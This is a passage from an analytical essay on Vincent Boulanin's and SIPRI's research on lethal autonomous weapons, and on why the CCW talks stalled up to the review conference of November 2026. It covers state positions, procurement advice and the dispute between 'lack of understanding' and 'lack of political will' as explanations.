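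Designers can make that judgement possible, though, and armed forces can require them to do so when they buy the weapon. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) made that case in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, which they took to Geneva in March. They also recommended that governments publish clear expectations for suppliers and discuss procurement in international talks. A buyer of a loitering munition, for example, could require a control that lets the operator set the time limit, and tests showing that the limit works. Governments can do this without a treaty, so the advice is useful while the talks are stalled, but a government that does not want such controls can leave them out of the contract.

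### Who paid for the studies, and who used them

None of the four governments that funded the mapping study was among the nine states the primer listed as clear supporters of a ban. SIPRI said the views in the studies were the authors' own, and there is no sign in the findings that a funder dictated them. The funding more likely affected the choice of subject, since governments looking for something between a ban and no new rules had good reason to pay for research on how much human control is enough.

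Ideas are easier to trace from states to SIPRI than from SIPRI to states. The 2020 report took its central question from the GGE's conclusions and its list of stages in a weapon's life from the group's 2018 report. It also cited working papers by the United States, Britain, France and Australia. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, the diplomat who chaired the GGE in 2019, attended the workshop, so the authors had access to him.

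The closest match between a study's recommendations and a later GGE agreement came in 2023, when the GGE agreed that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of these weapons' operations, much as the 2020 report had recommended. But the circle of people working on the issue was small, and delegates could have heard the idea in several ways. The Red Cross was promoting the same limits separately, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 had raised similar points at SIPRI's 2018 side event. Moyes also attended the 2019 workshop, as did Martin Hagström, who had spoken at the same side event and reviewed the mapping study before publication.

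Delegates did not follow some of the advice. Boulanin and Verbruggen had asked them to stop treating LAWS as a category, but nine years later states were still negotiating over what counts as LAWS. Scholars have cited the mapping study in work on autonomous weapons, and SIPRI has issued a Korean translation of the procurement report. These suggest that the studies have found readers, but not that they have changed any government's position.

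### The moral objection

A critic of this line of research could say that it lets military powers spend years discussing definitions, tests and degrees of control without deciding the moral question of whether a machine should ever select a person to kill. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the CCW meeting in April 2016 that allowing this would "reduce those humans to objects". If he was right, more accurate sensors would not solve the moral problem.

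In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that requiring a person to reason about every use of force would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those aimed at unoccupied military targets such as missiles. That exception might cover a Phalanx shooting down a missile, but not a Harpy diving into a crewed radar station. Even so, asking what type and degree of control is necessary assumes that a person need not reason about every use of force.

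Boulanin replies that states cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand. When the mapping study came out, he said that the ethical and legal debate should focus on how autonomy changes the way people make decisions in war, and SIPRI quoted him as wanting engineers present to explain "the actual ethical and legal challenges". The study's figures support him, since anyone drafting a broad ban needs to know that it would affect the air defences of dozens of countries.

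Still, the need to learn what a ban would cover is no reason to delay one until the research is complete. CCW parties prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before any army was known to have used them in war, because the injury was easy to describe and the parties found it abhorrent. Moral unease had also affected autonomous weapons even without a treaty. The mapping study reported that controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason why American, British and German programmes for loitering munitions never got past development. In May 2021, less than a year after its joint report with SIPRI, the Red Cross called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

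## Boulanin's explanations of why the talks stalled

Boulanin at first attributed the slow pace of the talks mainly to how little governments understood about autonomous weapons. His later accounts, most of them written with others, give more weight to conflicting military interests. In 2025, two of his SIPRI colleagues blamed a lack of political will. The review conference of November 2026 is a good test of these explanations because by then governments had been discussing the subject for more than twelve years.

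### The diagnosis of March 2016

Boulanin (2016) reviewed the talks in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, a paper for a network of European think tanks, a month before his first panel in Geneva. He read what governments had said at the first two informal meetings and interviewed officials from eleven countries, including Russia and the United States, as well as the CCW's support staff, Human Rights Watch and Article 36. None of the officials seemed willing to go beyond their government's public statements, and some governments declined to be interviewed because they had barely formed a position.

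The talks were still new. States had held only nine days of structured discussion. The treaty had 121 parties, and 65 states had expressed a view since 2013. Only Britain and the United States had published policies on autonomous weapons. Boulanin also thought the subject was unusually hard to define. A landmine is a recognizable object, but autonomy is a function that engineers can build into many kinds of weapon, or into a network of them. He borrowed the term "virtual reality" from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck to describe the situation of delegates who were supposed to decide on weapons that did not yet exist and, on some definitions, never would. He acknowledged in a footnote that on other definitions the Phalanx already counted as a lethal autonomous weapon.

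Delegates disagreed even about whether to try to define lethal autonomous weapons. In 2014 France called the task "difficult and premature" and the United States thought it "imprudent if not impossible". Richard Moyes of Article 36 also opposed an early definition, because he feared it would narrow the discussion to technical matters. China replied that talks without a clear definition would reach no meaningful conclusion. Germany and France wanted to separate autonomous weapons from automatic ones, which would have kept the Phalanx and similar weapons out of the discussion, while Sweden saw a continuum between the two.

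Boulanin sorted the states that had taken a position into four groups.

| Group in March 2016 | States | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of a ban | Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine, Zimbabwe | Wanted to prohibit LAWS |
| Supporters of meaningful human control | Austria, Chile, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | Welcomed the idea as a possible framework for the talks |
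| Established Western military powers | Australia, Canada, France, Israel, the United Kingdom, the United States | Preferred to continue at expert level and had reservations about meaningful human control |
| Other established military powers | Chiefly China, India and Russia | Valued autonomy in weapons but feared an arms race that would leave them further behind the United States |

Boulanin found that governments' positions had hardened between 2014 and 2015. Governments repeated or elaborated what they had already said, sometimes at the risk of moving further apart. This fits poorly with the idea that ignorance was the main obstacle, since a second week of expert presentations should then have brought them closer. Boulanin describes the Western military powers as seeing advantages in autonomous weapons and not wanting the talks to hold back the technology, which suggests another reason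 why the talks stalled.

As a remedy, Boulanin proposed a formal group of governmental experts (GGE), which he thought would give states more time for substantive discussion and force each to work out a national position. Germany, Ireland, Poland and Switzerland had wanted to create one for 2016, but France, Britain and the United States had called that premature. Boulanin expected the major military powers to resist any mandate that led towards a new protocol. He therefore suggested that the group first study the weapons' characteristics and the legal, ethical and security questions, and that states decide afterwards whether to discuss a protocol.

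He also thought it crucial to keep the Western military powers in the talks, because their practice would help set the norms for the next three decades. This is a reasonable concern, but it gives reluctant governments a good deal of leverage, since keeping them in means moving no faster than they allow.

### From definitions to military interests

Boulanin followed the talks in the *SIPRI Yearbook*, the institute's annual survey of armaments and disarmament. In *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, the chapter on 2016 by Davis, Boulanin and colleagues, he alone wrote the pages on LAWS, basing them partly on his own observation. In April 2016, states needed several long rounds of informal negotiation to agree even to recommend a GGE, and he noted that China and Russia expressed the strongest doubts. By December, only Russia still called the step premature.

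China had submitted a position paper that questioned whether existing law was adequate and supported a binding instrument similar to the protocol on blinding lasers. No other permanent member of the UN Security Council had gone that far. But according to Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen's account of 2018, *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, China wanted to ban only the use of LAWS, not their development or production. It also limited the category to lethal, fully autonomous weapons that nobody could stop once activated, that could not tell one situation from another, and that could evolve. A loitering munition with an abort switch would fall outside that definition. Disagreements over definitions can therefore be about whose weapons the rules will cover, which more technical knowledge does not settle.

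Boulanin and his two co-authors thought a growing tension between humanitarian demands and what certain states regarded as their military needs had deadlocked many of the CCW's discussions. In 2018, 28 states supported a binding instrument on LAWS. France and Germany proposed a political declaration as a compromise, and other states wanted to share good practice on legal reviews. Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States preferred to leave things as they were. The 2016 groups had already begun to break up, as Austria now supported a ban and South Korea, which had once supported meaningful human control, wanted no new measures.

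Russia and the United States said the group needed a working definition and a shared understanding of the problem before it could negotiate. Yet when states set the timetable for 2019, Russia insisted on seven days of meetings, although the group had recommended ten and some states wanted twenty. A government that sincerely wanted more understanding before negotiating had little reason to cut the time for reaching it, although some delegations had trouble paying for longer talks.

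In 2016 Boulanin wrote that states must define the scope of any arms control negotiation before it starts, although he thought they could discuss the problem without a fixed definition. By January 2019 he had given up on a technical definition. He told the European Science-Media Hub, in *A scientist's opinion* (2019), that states would find it extremely difficult to agree on terms that clearly separated existing weapons from future ones. As in the 2017 mapping study, he wanted states to focus on human control instead. He said the amount of control needed would vary between a counter-insurgency campaign and a fast-moving war between China and the United States, or between a city and the sea floor.

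As Boulanin and colleagues reported in the Yearbook, states already seemed to agree in 2018 that people should retain control over their weapons. The states disagreed about how much control was necessary and whether it required new law or already followed from existing law. A government could therefore accept everything Boulanin said about human control and still refuse to negotiate a treaty.

In the same interview he conceded that hype about AI had much to do with the attention the subject was getting, and that a cynic could point to more urgent problems, such as the smuggled small arms that were already killing people. He still thought the talks were useful because they made governments discuss military AI more broadly. By that standard the talks could be worthwhile without producing a treaty, though the campaign for a ban did not judge them that way.

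### His colleagues and the question of political will

Boulanin co-wrote the Yearbook's account of 2019. Laura Bruun, who wrote the next one alone, was more willing to question states' motives in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. When the pandemic began, most states favoured meeting online or in a mixture of formats, but Russia wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person. It stayed away from the September 2020 session, and the November session did not take place. Bruun thought some states, Russia in particular, might have exploited the argument over formalities to halt the process. She was right to be cautious about this, because Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela had also objected to online meetings, and the critics had practical reasons such as time differences and poor technology.

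That year Australia, India, Israel, Britain and the United States went beyond saying that they knew too little to decide. They argued that a binding instrument would be counterproductive, given the benefits they saw in using LAWS. Bruun noted that Australia, Israel and the United States were among the states developing autonomous weapons.

In a February 2025 essay for SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun, Alexander Blanchard and Netta Goussac set out the main complaints about the CCW. Its consensus rule had allowed some participants to block progress. Its focus on IHL left little room for human rights or for the danger that autonomous weapons might accidentally escalate a conflict. It had far fewer members than the UN General Assembly, and the draft under discussion did not cover software that recommends targets to soldiers, which Israel had reportedly used in Gaza.

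Boulanin and his co-authors summarized the case against the CCW fairly, but they did not accept the campaigners' view that states should leave it. They warned that another forum might run into the same geopolitical conflicts, duplicate work or produce incompatible rules, and that an agreement without the large military powers would have limited effect. They also pointed out that many states may regard the consensus requirement as an advantage.

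SIPRI's fullest study of the deadlock, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac 2025), came out that September. Boulanin did not write it, but Blanchard and Goussac thanked him and other colleagues for their advice, and he moderated the webinar at which they presented it, according to SIPRI. They had interviewed officials from all the UN's regional groups in confidence, along with people from NGOs. They attributed the lack of progress to "a deficit in political will and leadership" and denied that states lacked common ground.

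They had some evidence for this. Most states accepted the CCW as a suitable forum and IHL as the main legal framework. A growing number supported a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that can never be lawful and restrict the rest. In September 2025, 39 parties to the CCW declared that the rolling text was already a sufficient basis for the group to fulfil its mandate.

The interviews also help to explain the loss of political will. Officials said that a country was more likely to stress humanitarian risks if its foreign ministry was in charge of the national position, and the weapons' military usefulness if its defence ministry was. Some governments did not want to accept limits that their adversaries might not share, at a time when Finland, Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic states were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty for security reasons. Several officials doubted that states would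 agree on anything in the CCW until an autonomous weapon had caused a notorious disaster. They recalled that Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 had helped to bring about the treaty banning those weapons.

Besides a lack of political will, Blanchard and Goussac cited eroded trust, the limits of the available procedures, and the difficulty states had in formulating their concerns. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), Blanchard argued that a "ban or bust" debate hid the range of options governments were considering in private. If they were more open, he argued, they might discover that they agreed on more than they realized, though he admitted that they might equally find a common position harder to reach. The interviews were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which is more likely. Hidden flexibility also helps only if the governments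 that can block a decision have some of it.

### The campaigners' explanation and the opponents' reply

Campaigners have been more willing to name the governments they blame. After the failed review conference of 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) said that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were chiefly responsible for preventing a majority from opening negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2022) attributed the CCW's failure to the lack of a common purpose, reliance on consensus, the absence of deadlines and threats to the participation of outsiders. Project Ploughshares said in *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* that few states will prohibit capabilities they increasingly regard as the future of warfare.

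The consensus rule lets a few governments stop the rest, but it doesn't explain why they want to. The parties used the same procedure for blinding lasers and agreed on a ban within two years. The rule blocks agreement when a state with something to lose is prepared to use it.

Opponents reply that existing law is enough. Russia's foreign ministry took this view as early as July 2014, in written answers to SIPRI that Boulanin cited. It said there were "already barriers" to developing such weapons, namely legal reviews and the Martens Clause. The United States has relied more on the argument that states cannot judge a technology before they know how it will develop. This argument has some merit, since a treaty drafted too early could prohibit the wrong things and miss the most common uses. Britain also preferred existing law, but it did not simply stall. In 2022 it proposed that the GGE write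 a document explaining how IHL applies to autonomous weapons.

It would therefore be unfair to treat every refusal to negotiate as bad faith. A government can understand these weapons well and sincerely believe that they need no new rules. Such a government disagrees with the treaty's supporters about policy, and more expert briefings are unlikely to change its mind. The American position on definitions is especially hard to attribute to a lack of knowledge, because the Pentagon had adopted a working definition of autonomous weapons in 2012, two years before American diplomats told the CCW that defining the terms might be impossible. Boulanin noticed that the diplomats did not present the Pentagon's definition at the meetings.

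### The review conference of November 2026

Delegates came to the review conference with an agreed text, the elements that the GGE had adopted in September. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

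The proposal failed, and on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, without committing to make it binding. ABC News reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. The accusation fits what both governments had said for years, though activists are not neutral and the conference decides by consensus, so there is no record of votes to check it against. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

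Boulanin's original explanation fits part of this history well. In early 2016 he counted nine supporters of a ban, and most parties to the CCW had said nothing or were undecided. Ten years later, 98 states wanted binding rules. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a binding instrument need not be a complete ban and some of the 98 may not belong to the CCW (three of the 28 supporters in 2018 did not). Campaigning, the war in Ukraine and the UN secretary-general's call for a treaty by 2026 may also have persuaded governments. Even so, many states that had been unsure now knew what they wanted, which is roughly what Boulanin had hoped longer talks would achieve.

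Lack of understanding is a much poorer explanation of why the 98 did not get their way. Russia had held broadly the same position for twelve years, through all the expert panels, studies and drafts. The CCW's record on incendiary weapons also counts against this explanation. Armies have used these weapons for generations and their effects are well known. Yet Boulanin and colleagues recorded that in 2018 Russia, with some backing from China and Cuba, blocked proposals to keep even a discussion of them on the agenda. Since the parties could not make progress on weapons they understood well, better knowledge of autonomous weapons was unlikely to be enough.

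Lack of will is therefore the better explanation of the 2026 outcome, and Boulanin partly foresaw it. His forecast that the major military powers would resist a protocol has held up better than his hope that a formal group could narrow the differences enough to make one possible.

The treaty's supporters have also held back. They could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did over landmines and cluster munitions, or turn to the General Assembly, which can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority. The officials whom Blanchard and Goussac interviewed agreed that choosing a new course before the GGE's mandate ended in 2026 would be wrong. Many worried that a treaty without the states most likely to use the weapons would achieve little, and some regretted how quickly the supporters of a nuclear weapons ban had gone ahead without the nuclear powers.

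The UN also has a separate track on military AI in general, with dialogues planned for 2027 and 2028. It could take up questions the CCW leaves out, such as software that recommends targets. But the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI explicitly excluded autonomous weapons, and Blanchard and Goussac found that some supporters of a treaty wanted to keep the subjects separate. They feared that merging them would amount to admitting the CCW had failed, and would end hope of a treaty devoted to autonomous weapons. The extension to 2028 gives cautious governments the same reason to wait that they had before 2026.
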